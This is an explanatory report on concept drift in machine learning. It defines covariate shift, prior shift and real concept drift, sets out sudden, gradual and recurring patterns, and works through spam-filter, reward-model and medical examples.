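# Concept drift in machine learning: types, detection and adaptation

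## What a model learns from past data, and how that data goes out of date

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a machine-learning model has to predict. A model learns regularities from past examples. If the process behind those examples changes, the regularities weaken or disappear, and the predictions get worse even though the model has not changed.

Email spam filters are the usual example. A filter that sorted last year's mail almost without error may let through a lot of this year's spam. This is partly because spammers rewrite their messages to get past filters. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) lists other causes: the content and look of email change anyway, and users change their minds about which mail they want. New subjects also appear. One of the ten categories of spam text messages in the study *SpamDam*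 (2024) is fraud about COVID-19, which no filter built in 2018 could have seen.

How much damage this does varies a lot. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) trained the same kind of filter on successively older months of one person's mail and tested each version on the most recent month. They measured error as the share of random pairs, each with one spam and one legitimate message, in which the filter ranked the legitimate message as more spam-like. The error was 0.02% with fresh training mail, and 0.2% and 0.1% with mail about six and seven months old, respectively. In a second person's mailbox, from which they had first removed dates and similar clues, about ten months of ageing raised the error only from about 0.015% to 0.025%, a difference well within the uncertainty of the measurement.

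Newer results from computer security are less encouraging. Malware often contacts its operators through web addresses that an algorithm generates in bulk. *DRIFT* (2026) reports tests of three detectors for such addresses, each trained on data up to a given year and tested on data from later years. Even detectors trained on data as recent as 2023 started with fairly low error but degraded rapidly within one or two years. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) examines the same problem in phishing email, where the attacks also grow more sophisticated over time.

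### The joint distribution and expected loss

X is the input and Y is the label to predict. For a spam filter, X is the message, including its words and headers, and Y is either "spam" or "wanted". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It combines the mix of messages that arrive, P(X), with the chance that a given message is spam, P(Y|X), since P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

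A model is a function f that turns an input into a prediction. A loss function L puts a number on each mistake; the simplest charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average of that number over the joint distribution:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ], with (X,Y) drawn from P

Under the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is the probability of an error. Nobody can compute it exactly, because P is unknown. Training instead makes the average loss small on a finite set of past examples, and that average is a fair guide to future performance only if past and future examples come from the same distribution. Žliobaitė, Pechenizkiy and Gama, in *An overview of concept drift applications*, call this the traditional assumption of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). Martins da Cruz and Cormack point out that it is false for email, because the messages a filter will have to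 sort do not exist yet when it is trained.

Suppose a filter flags every message that contains the word "prize" and no others.

| Kind of message | Share last year | Share this year |
|---|---|---|
| "prize" present, spam | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "prize" present, wanted | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| "prize" absent, spam | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| "prize" absent, wanted | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Last year the filter misclassified 0.02 + 0.05, or 7%, of messages. This year spammers have dropped the word "prize" from most of their mail, and the same filter misclassifies 0.02 + 0.25, or 27%. Retraining would not help unless the filter is given another input. Messages with "prize" are still mostly spam and the rest are still mostly wanted, so flagging the word remains the best rule available with this input alone.

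Concept drift between two times t₀ and t₁ means that the joint distribution differs between them:

P at t₀ of (X,Y) ≠ P at t₁ of (X,Y)

Taken literally, this definition counts even a change too small to alter a single prediction. Gama and colleagues therefore hold that only changes that affect predictions require adaptation. Engineers also see only samples from the distribution, so a week of poor results from a filter may be due to drift or chance. The right response depends on whether the change is in the inputs, the proportions of the labels, or the relation between inputs and labels.

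### Data streams and test-then-train evaluation

Most work on drift assumes a data stream, in which examples arrive in time order, possibly without end, and are often too many to store. Gama and colleagues describe an adaptive model as processing such a stream in a loop. The model predicts a label for each new input. Later, the true label arrives and the system computes the loss. It may then use the labelled example to update the model before the next input arrives.

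How soon a prediction can be checked depends on the application. A shop that forecasts food sales knows the next day whether it was right. A lender that predicts bankruptcy within a year has to wait the year, as Žliobaitė and colleagues note. A spam filter depends on its user to report mistakes. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam (2007) simulated filters in use and assumed that the recipient reports every misclassified message accurately and immediately. They called this an idealization, and it makes any filter that can learn from corrections look better than it would in practice.

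Drift also makes the standard way of measuring accuracy unreliable. In k-fold cross-validation, a researcher splits the data at random into k parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. With data from a stream, this means training the model on examples that are newer than some of those it has to predict. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, explains that the scores come out too high because programs within one malware family resemble each other, so a random split puts close relatives of the test programs into the training set. If the collection is badly dated, the classifier may also learn to tell old programs from new ones instead of harmful programs from harmless ones.

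Martins da Cruz and Cormack encountered this problem with email. When they trained a filter on old legitimate mail and recent spam, its error on legitimate mail rose sharply, while its error on spam almost disappeared. The filter had learned to detect recent messages. Timestamps, server names, software versions and the use of daylight saving time all revealed a message's date, and the effect went away once they removed these clues.

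Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, uses examples in the order they arrive. Each new example is used to test the model before the model trains on it, so the model is never tested on an example it has already seen, and no data has to be set aside. The researcher keeps a running average of the loss over all examples so far.

That running average reacts slowly. If a filter errs on 1% of its first 9,000 messages and on 10% of the next 1,000, its cumulative error is 190 out of 10,000, or 1.9%, even though it is now getting one message in ten wrong. The common remedy is to average over a window of recent examples only, or to give older losses steadily less weight. Even then, the result comes from a single run through the data in one fixed order, which may happen to favour the method being tested. Gama and colleagues mention a partial remedy, which is to repeat the test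 on reshuffled copies of the stream that keep neighbouring examples close together.

### From hidden contexts to dataset shift

The idea of concept drift is about forty years old. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, give the example of a fox that has to revise its picture of a rabbit as the rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. They also describe the problem that has occupied the field since, which is how to tell whether a failed prediction is noise or a sign that the concept has begun to drift. Their program, STAGGER, kept two weights for each feature, one for when the feature was present and one for when it was absent. It recomputed both from running counts of successes and failures, so a single unexpected result changed them only slightly and a large change took a long run of such results.

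Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, proposed that concepts drift because the correct label depends on context that the learner cannot observe. For example, "mild weather" means different temperatures in Siberia and Central Africa, so if a learner receives temperatures without locations, the correct label for the same temperature can change with nothing in the data to explain it. Their algorithms relied only on a window of recent examples and stored old concept descriptions in case an earlier context returned.

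Widmer and Kubat also report a theoretical result from Helmbold and Long that no learner can follow a concept that may change in any way, for instance by flipping at random between "everything is positive" and "nothing is positive" after each example. Every method of adaptation therefore depends on the change being slow, rare or otherwise restricted. In their own algorithms, Widmer and Kubat allowed large changes but assumed stable periods in between.

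A second line of work, named after the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, started from separate training and test datasets rather than a stream. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found the same basic idea under several names, including "changing environments", "fracture points" and "contrast mining", and contradictory definitions of a single term. They proposed "dataset shift" for any difference between the training and test joint distributions, and "concept shift" for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In 2014, ACM Computing Surveys published the final version of the survey by Gama and colleagues, *A survey on concept drift adaptation*, which brought the scattered methods for streams under one scheme. It has 2,687 citations in Scopus.

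Researchers still define concept drift differently. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that some researchers treat it as one subcategory of dataset shift, but they use the term for any change in the joint distribution because a growing number of publications do. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) gives the same broad definition. A report of "no concept drift" may therefore mean only that P(Y|X) did not change, even if the inputs changed completely.

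This report uses the term "concept drift" broadly. A concept is the joint distribution P(X,Y) at a given time, and concept drift is any change in that distribution. A change in P(Y|X) is called real concept drift. "Dataset shift" means the same as concept drift, but describes the change as a difference between two datasets.

### Reward models, Bradley-Terry and the KL penalty

A reward model is also fitted to past data, in this case judgments. Developers want to train language models to give answers that people find good, but no formula for "good" exists. So they show human or AI judges a prompt with two possible responses and ask which is better, because judges can more easily be consistent when choosing between two responses than when scoring each out of ten. In the terms used above, the input X is the prompt and the two responses, and the label Y is the judge's choice.

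The reward model gives each response a a score r(a), which depends on the prompt as well. To connect scores with choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(judge prefers a to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose response a scores 1.5 and response b scores 0.4. The gap is 1.1, and exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, so the predicted chance that the judge prefers a is 1/(1 + 0.33), or 75%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The loss on a comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.29 if the judge preferred a and 1.39 if the judge preferred b.

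The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. The 75% could describe one judge who wavers, or a group in which three quarters firmly prefer a and one quarter firmly prefer b. In the second case, a different mix of judges would give a different number.

Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the policy, which is the system that writes the responses. A policy π assigns a probability to each possible response, and training shifts probability towards responses with high scores. Left to itself this would go as far as it could, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

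maximize: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For each response, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under π and its probability under π_ref, and average these logarithms using the probabilities under π:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) × ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. Swapping the two policies generally changes the result, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving one policy away from the other.

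If the reference policy produces each of the same two responses half the time, its average reward is 0.95. A policy that produces response a 90% of the time has an average reward of 1.39 and a divergence of 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.18 and the net value is 1.21. Producing response a every time would raise the reward to 1.5, but the penalty would rise to 0.35 and the net value would fall to 1.15. The best policy at this β is almost exactly the 90/10 one. At β = 1 it would be 75/25, and at β = 0.1 it would produce response b about once in 60,000 attempts.

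The KL penalty is used because the judges compared only certain responses, often ones generated by the reference policy or a similar one. The farther the policy moves from the reference, the less informative those comparisons are about the responses it now produces, and past some point a higher score may go with a worse response (overoptimization). But KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved. A small move can still produce responses that the reward model overrates, and the divergence does not change if the judges' preferences change while the policy stays the same.

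## Covariate shift, prior shift and real concept drift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors in two different ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

The first line is the split from the previous section. For email, the second starts with how much of the mail is spam, then describes the make-up of spam and of wanted mail. Both lines describe the same distribution, but in each of them one factor can change while the other stays where it was. This leads to three definitions:

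- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. "Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input.
- Prior shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. P(Y) is the "prior" because it is the probability of a label before anyone has looked at the input.
- Real concept drift: P(Y|X) changes, so the same input has a different chance of each label. The definition puts no condition on P(X) or P(Y).

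### One mailbox and three changes

Suppose 40% of the messages in a mailbox contain a link. Of these, 60% are spam, compared with 10% of the messages without a link, so spam makes up 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 30%, of the mail. If the filter's only input is whether a message contains a link, the best rule is to flag every message that does. This rule wrongly flags 16% of all mail and misses spam amounting to another 6%, for an error of 22%. Links appear in 80% of the spam (0.24 out of 0.30) and 23% of the wanted mail (0.16 out of 0.70).

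(a) The share of messages with links rises to 70%, while the 60% and the 10% stay the same. This is covariate shift. Spam rises to 45% of the mail because more messages contain links.

(b) Spammers send much more of the same spam, until it makes up 60% of the mail. As before, 80% of spam and 23% of wanted mail contain links, so this is prior shift. Links now appear in 57% of messages, and the chances of spam are:

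P(spam|link) = 0.48 / 0.571 = 0.84

P(spam|no link) = 0.12 / 0.429 = 0.28

The probability of spam has risen for messages with and without a link, although the features of spam and of wanted mail have not changed. The odds that a message is spam are P(spam)/P(wanted) multiplied by P(X|spam)/P(X|wanted). Prior shift changes only the first ratio, so it multiplies the odds for every message by the same factor. Here that ratio goes from 0.3/0.7 to 0.6/0.4, a factor of 3.5, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 5.25 for a message with a link and from 0.11 to 0.39 for one without.

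(c) Spammers stop using links, while legitimate senders start using them more. Now 15% of messages with a link are spam, compared with 40% of messages without one. Links still appear in 40% of messages, and spam still makes up 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 30%, of the mail, so tracking either rate alone would show no change. This is real concept drift, and the old rule is now wrong more than half the time.

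| | Before | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a link | 40% | 70% | 57% | 40% |
| Spam overall | 30% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| Spam among messages with a link | 60% | 60% | 84% | 15% |
| Spam among messages without a link | 10% | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| Links among spam | 80% | 93% | 80% | 20% |
| Links among wanted mail | 23% | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| Error of the rule "flag links" | 22% | 31% | 21% | 58% |
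| Lowest error any rule can reach | 22% | 31% | 21% | 30% |

### Accuracy and the decision boundary

Surveys often describe the types more simply than this table does. Lu and colleagues write that a change in P(X) alone does not affect the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different predictions, while a change in P(Y|X) moves the boundary and lowers accuracy. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, a comparison of methods for streams with rare classes and late labels, Awad and Sengar (2026) add that a change in P(X) or P(Y) alone does not require the model to adapt. These descriptions can easily lead readers to believe that only real concept drift harms accuracy.

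Case (a) contradicts that belief. A model's error is an average of its error e(x) on each kind of input, weighted by how common that kind is:

R(f) = Σ P(x) × e(x)

Covariate shift changes the weights but leaves every e(x) the same. The filter errs on 40% of messages with links and on 10% of the others, so its total error rises from 22% to 31% as links become more common. If links had become rarer, the total would have fallen. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also warns that a model's error can change while P(Y|X) stays the same. As with the "prize" filter, though, retraining would not help, because the old rule is still the best one. An engineer who watched only the error rate might therefore retrain unnecessarily.

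Real concept drift does not always lower accuracy or move the decision boundary, either. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best prediction for an input changes only when the probability of a label crosses one half. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) describes a factory whose output is half product a and half product b, each with a 10% chance of a defect. The factory then halves product a's defect rate to 5%. P(Y|X) has changed, but "no defect" is still the best prediction for both products, and its error drops from 10% to 7.5%.

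In case (b), too, no probability crosses one half. The best rule would change only if spam rose above about 79% of the mail, when the filter should flag everything, or fell below about 22%, when it should flag nothing. These figures assume that both kinds of error are equally bad. If losing a wanted message is four times as bad as letting spam through, the filter should flag a message only when the chance of spam exceeds 80%. It should then flag nothing before the change and every message with a link afterwards. A filter that reports probabilities also gives wrong ones for all messages after the change, such as 60% where the right figure is 84%.

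Prior shift can also move the boundary when the costs are equal. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of them from patients with the disease. In January far more patients have it. If their true share is 5%, the odds of pneumonia for every X-ray are about 53 times higher than in August, and an image that implied a 10% probability of pneumonia then now implies 85%. The advice to ignore changes in P(Y) is therefore unsafe as a general rule. Awad and Sengar's results on artificial streams do not depend on that advice, since they kept the class proportions constant there. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, are more careful and say only that real drift "can affect" the boundary.

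### Where the types overlap

Covariate shift and real concept drift are mutually exclusive, since P(Y|X) stays the same in the first and changes in the second. Together they cover every possible drift, because if the joint distribution changes and P(Y|X) does not, P(X) must have changed.

Prior shift can occur with either covariate shift or real concept drift. It usually comes with real concept drift, as in case (b). The exception is when the input fully determines the label. If every message with a link were spam and no other message were, the odds of spam would be infinite or zero, and multiplying them by 3.5 would not change them. More spam would then just mean more messages with links, so the change would be both prior shift and covariate shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, part of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, mentions this case and adds that methods built for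 prior shift are often more convenient there, because labels are simpler than inputs.

Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) point out in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that a change in any one of P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) brings a change in at least one other. The covariate shift in case (a), for example, changed three of the four.

Researchers disagree about how often P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such mixtures rarer than the other types of shift and impossible to solve. Lu and colleagues say that the two changes occur together in many applications. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, offers some evidence for Lu and colleagues' view from INSECTS, a benchmark of real data recorded under controlled temperatures, with five documented change points. Oda computed one statistic for change in the inputs and another for change in P(Y|X), whose sum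 can be at most 0.69. At the documented changes, the input statistic was between 0.26 and 0.31 and the P(Y|X) statistic was between 0.13 and 0.24, so all five changes were mixtures.

The definitions also have a gap, because P(Y|X) is defined only for inputs that can occur. In 2018, for example, the probability that a message about COVID-19 was spam was undefined, so nobody can say whether it later changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) calls the change in P(Y|X) ill-defined in such cases. Oda's detector returns a separate result for them, "incomparable", when the old and new inputs barely overlap. The advice is then to collect new data, because the existing data cannot establish that the old relation still holds.

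### Why covariate shift hurts some models and not others

In case (a), the error of the best possible filter rose along with that of the actual one. Covariate shift can also make a model perform worse than the best available one, but only if the model was already wrong about P(Y|X) in a region where few inputs used to fall. A model that has P(Y|X) right for every input stays right however the mix of inputs changes. A model that is wrong in such a region either is too simple to be right everywhere ("misspecified") or had too few training examples from that region.

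When a model is misspecified, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, a shift in the inputs can change which fit is best even if the relation between X and Y stays the same. Suppose that Y is exactly X², and that the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is Y = X − 1/6, which is never off by more than 0.17 on that range. If the inputs move to the range from 1 to 2, this line predicts 1.33 at X = 1.5, where the right answer is 2.25. The best line for the new range, Y = 3X − 13/6, predicts 2.33.

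Amos Storkey argues in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that refitting of this kind only saves computation. It lets a simple model work in one region, whereas a richer model would have been right in both. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) supports this for cases where the model family contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs. It proves that, for a large set of such problems, ordinary fitting on the old data alone is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, is useful mainly when the model is misspecified.

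Even a model of the right form needs data. The error bound in that proof shrinks as the number of old examples grows, but it is larger when those examples carry little information about how to predict on the new inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) warn more generally in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* that, with finite data, learning may favour simple functions that fit well where old inputs were common but badly where new inputs are common.

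Webb and colleagues produced two kinds of failure by simulating covariate shift. Their artificial data had five inputs with three values each, giving 243 combinations. Each combination had one fixed label, so a perfect rule existed. After 100,000 examples, they changed only how common the combinations were. The error of most tree learners jumped, by more for larger shifts, because some combinations had been too rare for the trees to learn to separate them. Later their error often fell below the error on streams without any shift, because the once-rare combinations now came up often enough to learn. In a longer run, a million examples after a large shift, the tree that had gone through the shift was more accurate than the one that had not in 126 streams and less accurate in 75. Naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class and so cannot represent most such rules, never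 got back to the error it had without the shift.

Retraining gains almost nothing when the model already fits the new inputs. On an artificial stream with covariate shift only, Oda measured an accuracy of 89.4% for a model left unchanged and 89.6% for one retrained after the alarm, which required 2,000 new labels. On a stream where the labelling rule itself changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2%. Leaving a model alone under covariate shift is therefore sound only if the model was already good in the region that the inputs have moved to. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) observes that a boundary that was always wrong in that region may go unnoticed until the inputs shift.

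### Causal direction

New messages without labels do not show which type of change has taken place. Suppose that the share of messages with links rises from 40% to 57%. Prior shift, as in case (b), would explain the rise exactly, with spam at 60% of the mail. Covariate shift would explain it equally well, but with spam at 39%. Tasche (2023) calls the problem ill-posed because it has no single answer without an added assumption. A common way to choose an assumption is to ask whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

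Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect is independent of how common each cause is, so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change with it. Where the features cause the label, P(Y|X) is the mechanism. A change in P(X) should not affect it, so covariate shift is the type to expect. Where the label causes the features, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and prior shift is the type to expect. P(Y|X) is then an inference from effect to cause rather than a mechanism, and it depends on how common the causes are.

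Storkey's example of the first direction is predicting lung cancer five years ahead from present smoking habits, which future cancer cannot cause. If a ban on smoking in public changes how much people smoke, the risk for someone with a given habit should stay the same. Diagnosis goes the other way, because diseases cause symptoms. Lipton and colleagues note that during an outbreak, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, even though the symptoms pneumonia causes may not change. A doctor who assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability of pneumonia given a cough and miss cases.

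It is not always obvious whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. Storkey uses spam to illustrate prior shift, which makes sense if a sender first decides to send spam and then writes the words. But if the label records whether the recipient wanted the message, the message comes before the label, and a change in what the recipient wants is real concept drift. Similarly, the judges whose choices train a reward model read the responses before they choose. Moreno-Torres and colleagues classify credit card fraud as a case where features cause the label, since the card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, but one could equally say that a thief's intention causes the behaviour.

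Webb and colleagues doubt that causal direction belongs in the definitions. They argue that in many real tasks some inputs cause the label, others result from it, and still others share a cause with it. They add that many learning systems use only the correlations. The first objection is serious. The second is weaker, because correlations in old data do not show which of them will last, which is the information the causal account is meant to provide.

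The independence assumption is a further limit. Schölkopf and colleagues find it plausible for mechanisms of nature, such as the cell's splicing of genetic sequences, but it may not hold for spam, because spammers change what spam looks like when filters catch it. P(X|Y) may then change at the same time as P(Y), in which case neither covariate shift nor prior shift describes the result.

### Competing names

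| Change | Name used here | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| P(X,Y) changes | Concept drift | Dataset shift, concept shift |
| P(X) changes, P(Y\|X) stays the same | Covariate shift | Virtual drift, population drift, pure covariate drift |
| P(Y) changes, P(X\|Y) stays the same | Prior shift | Label shift, target shift, prior probability shift |
| P(Y\|X) changes | Real concept drift | Concept shift, class drift; actual drift if P(X) stays the same |

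Several of these names have more than one meaning. "Concept shift" is the most ambiguous. Bayram and colleagues found it used for any change in the joint distribution, for a change in P(Y|X), and for any sudden change. "Virtual drift" usually means covariate shift, but Webb and colleagues give it as the common name for any change in P(X), even when P(Y|X) also changes. They also list "prior probability shift" among the names for a change in P(Y|X). "Covariate shift" has also had opposite definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues quote a paper by Cieslak and Chawla that defines it as a change in P(Y|X).

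Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to settle what the terms mean by including causal direction in their definitions. Under these definitions, covariate shift can occur only where X causes Y, and prior shift only where Y causes X. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) applied the definitions to data streams. One drawback is that two people with identical data may have to use different names for the same change if they disagree about the causal direction.

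Even careful authors mix up the types in their examples. Khan and Sadaoui use credit card fraud to illustrate a mixture of real and virtual drift. They call holiday changes in shoppers' spending real drift and fraudsters' new tactics virtual drift. The reverse would be more natural, because a change in ordinary spending is primarily a change in the inputs, while new tactics change which transactions are likely to be fraudulent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example of covariate shift in which the best decision boundary moves, which their own definition rules out. The inputs of two classes form bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5, and the second curve then moves to 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary moves from 0 to −0.5. An input of −0.25 used to belong more probably to the first class and now belongs more probably to the second, so this is real concept drift.

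## Sudden, gradual and recurring change

The definitions of covariate shift, prior shift and real concept drift compare the data at two moments but don't describe how it changed in between. If the chance that a message with a link is spam is 0.6 in January and 0.9 in June, it may have jumped overnight, risen a little every week, or gone up and down several times. The pattern of change affects how much of the old data is still useful and whether data from January might become useful again.

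### Five patterns over time

Researchers commonly distinguish these patterns:

- Sudden drift: a new concept replaces the old one at once, or nearly so. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of consumers' behaviour when the COVID-19 pandemic began.
- Gradual drift: both concepts produce data for a while, and the share of the new one grows. Webb and colleagues describe the replacement of a faulty node in a sensor network. Technicians switch the old and new nodes on and off during testing, so readings from the two alternate until only the new node remains.
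- Incremental drift: the concept itself moves through intermediate states. An example is a patient who slowly becomes resistant to a drug, a case that Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, mention as a change in the relation between dose and effect.
- Recurring drift: an earlier concept returns, as when someone uses a phone app in one way at work and in another at home. If several concepts return in a fixed order, like the seasons, the drift is cyclical.
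- Blip: another concept replaces the usual one very briefly. Sales at an online shop on Cyber Monday, a one-day discount event, look unlike those on most other days. An outlier is a single odd example, and most researchers do not count it as drift.

"Sudden" and "briefly" need thresholds. Webb and colleagues call a concept stable if the distribution stays the same for a minimum time, and a drift sudden if the gap between two stable concepts is within a maximum length. The user sets both limits. Their formula for a blip seems to be a mistake, because it repeats the one for sudden drift with a different limit and so restricts the gap between two concepts instead of how long the blip lasts. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift: an Overview*, objects to strict categories because speed and frequency are relative to the stretch of data under study. For example, a change that takes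 a week is sudden in a ten-year record but slow in hourly data.

The terms "gradual" and "incremental" cause the most confusion. Žliobaitė found that the literature used "gradual" for both patterns and proposed separate names. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) also separates them, but Khan and Sadaoui report that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift. Lu and colleagues describe the intermediate states of incremental drift as mixtures of the old and new concepts, which is close to how others define gradual drift. Webb and colleagues use "gradual" for any drift that stays below a set amount of change within a set time, and call the mixture "probabilistic drift":

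P at t = (1 − f) × P_old + f × P_new, where f rises from 0 to 1 over time

Gradual and incremental drift can produce the same data when there is only one yes-or-no input, such as whether a message contains a link. Suppose the probability that a message with a link is spam rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Halfway through a gradual drift, half of these messages come from the old concept and half from the new one, so 75% are spam. Halfway through an incremental drift, all of them come from a single intermediate concept, under which 75% are also spam.

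More detailed inputs can distinguish gradual drift from incremental drift. If the wing beats of insects passing a sensor change from about 400 to about 500 per second, gradual drift produces two clusters, with almost nothing near 450. Incremental drift produces a single cluster that moves through 450, where a model trained on the two end points had no examples.

Even the standard examples are ambiguous. Webb and colleagues illustrate incremental drift with the introduction of credit card chips, which changed the kinds of fraud criminals could commit. But while customers were still receiving their new cards, the stream mixed transactions from old and new cards, which fits the mixture formula equally well. Webb and colleagues accept that a drift can be both incremental and probabilistic.

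### Magnitude, duration, path length and rate

Webb and colleagues argue that numbers would describe drift more exactly than these names. They propose four measures, all based on a distance D between the distributions at two times:

magnitude from t to u = D(t, u)

duration from t to u = u − t

path length from t to u = sum of D over successive short steps from t to u, as the steps shrink to zero

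rate at t = D(t − h/2, t + h/2) / h, as h shrinks to zero

The average rate is the path length divided by the duration. Users can apply the measures to the joint distribution or to one part of it, such as P(X) or P(Y|X).

Webb and colleagues leave the choice of distance D open, but they prefer one that is the same in both directions and never greater than the total distance through a third distribution. In their experiments they use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and ranges from 0 to 1. They also mention Kullback-Leibler divergence, but it does not work for path length. Between two very similar distributions, it shrinks with the square of the step, so halving every step roughly halves the total, and the path length of any smooth drift approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

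In the following table, D is simply the absolute difference in P(spam|link), and the measures run from week 1 to week 8.

| Pattern | P(spam\|link) in weeks 1 to 8 | Magnitude | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradual | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Incremental | 0.6, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
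| Recurring | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Blip | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

In the recurring case, the probability rises by 0.3 and later falls by 0.3. The magnitude is zero because the last week is the same as the first, but the path length is 0.6. The duration is seven weeks, so the average rate is about 0.09 a week. Comparing only the first and last weeks would show no drift, even though for three weeks a filter that reported 60% for these messages was 30 percentage points too low.

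The blip has the same magnitude and path length, and differs only in the time spent at 0.9. The values in the gradual row depend on the time scale. Here, each week's data come entirely from one concept or the other. If the two concepts were mixed within each week, the weekly figure would climb smoothly and the path length would be 0.3, as in incremental drift. The rate is of little use for sudden drift because it is infinite at the jump and zero everywhere else.

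Path length is also hard to estimate from samples, because random errors add to it at every step. Suppose that P(spam|link) stays at 0.6 and an engineer estimates it each week from 100 messages with links. Successive estimates will differ by about 0.055 on average through chance alone. Over seven steps, these differences add up to about 0.39, which is more than the true path length of the sudden drift in the table.

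### Hidden context

A recurring change in P(Y|X) often comes from a variable that nobody recorded. Widmer and Kubat, who named such variables "hidden context", describe a program that learned to move work away from overloaded computers in a cluster. Its only inputs were the lengths of the queues for processors and disks. Whether a given queue length meant overload depended on the mix of jobs, which varied over time and could return to an earlier state.

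If C is the unrecorded variable, the relation between the recorded inputs and the label is an average over its values:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, C = c) × P(C = c|X), summed over all values c

P(Y|X) can therefore change even if P(Y|X,C) is constant, because the values of C become more or less common. Suppose that P(spam|link) is 0.9 every December and 0.6 in every other month. For a filter whose only input is the link, this is real concept drift twice a year. If the month is a second input, P(spam|link, month) stays constant and only the distribution of months in the data changes, which is covariate shift. Whether a change counts as real concept drift can thus depend on which variables the data contain.

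Barboza and colleagues give a medical example, in which severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. The following numbers show the effect:

| | Mild illness | Severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive the treatment | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery with treatment | 90% | 40% |
| Recovery without treatment | 80% | 30% |

If half of the patients are severely ill, 50% of treated patients recover. If the severely ill share falls to 20%, the recovery rate rises to 65%, although the treatment works as well as before for both severely ill and other patients. This change is real concept drift for a model without severity as an input, and covariate shift for a model that includes it.

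This is an exception to the previous section's rule of thumb that covariate shift is the type to expect when the features cause the label. Treatment affects recovery here, but P(Y|X) still changes because the inputs omit another cause of recovery.

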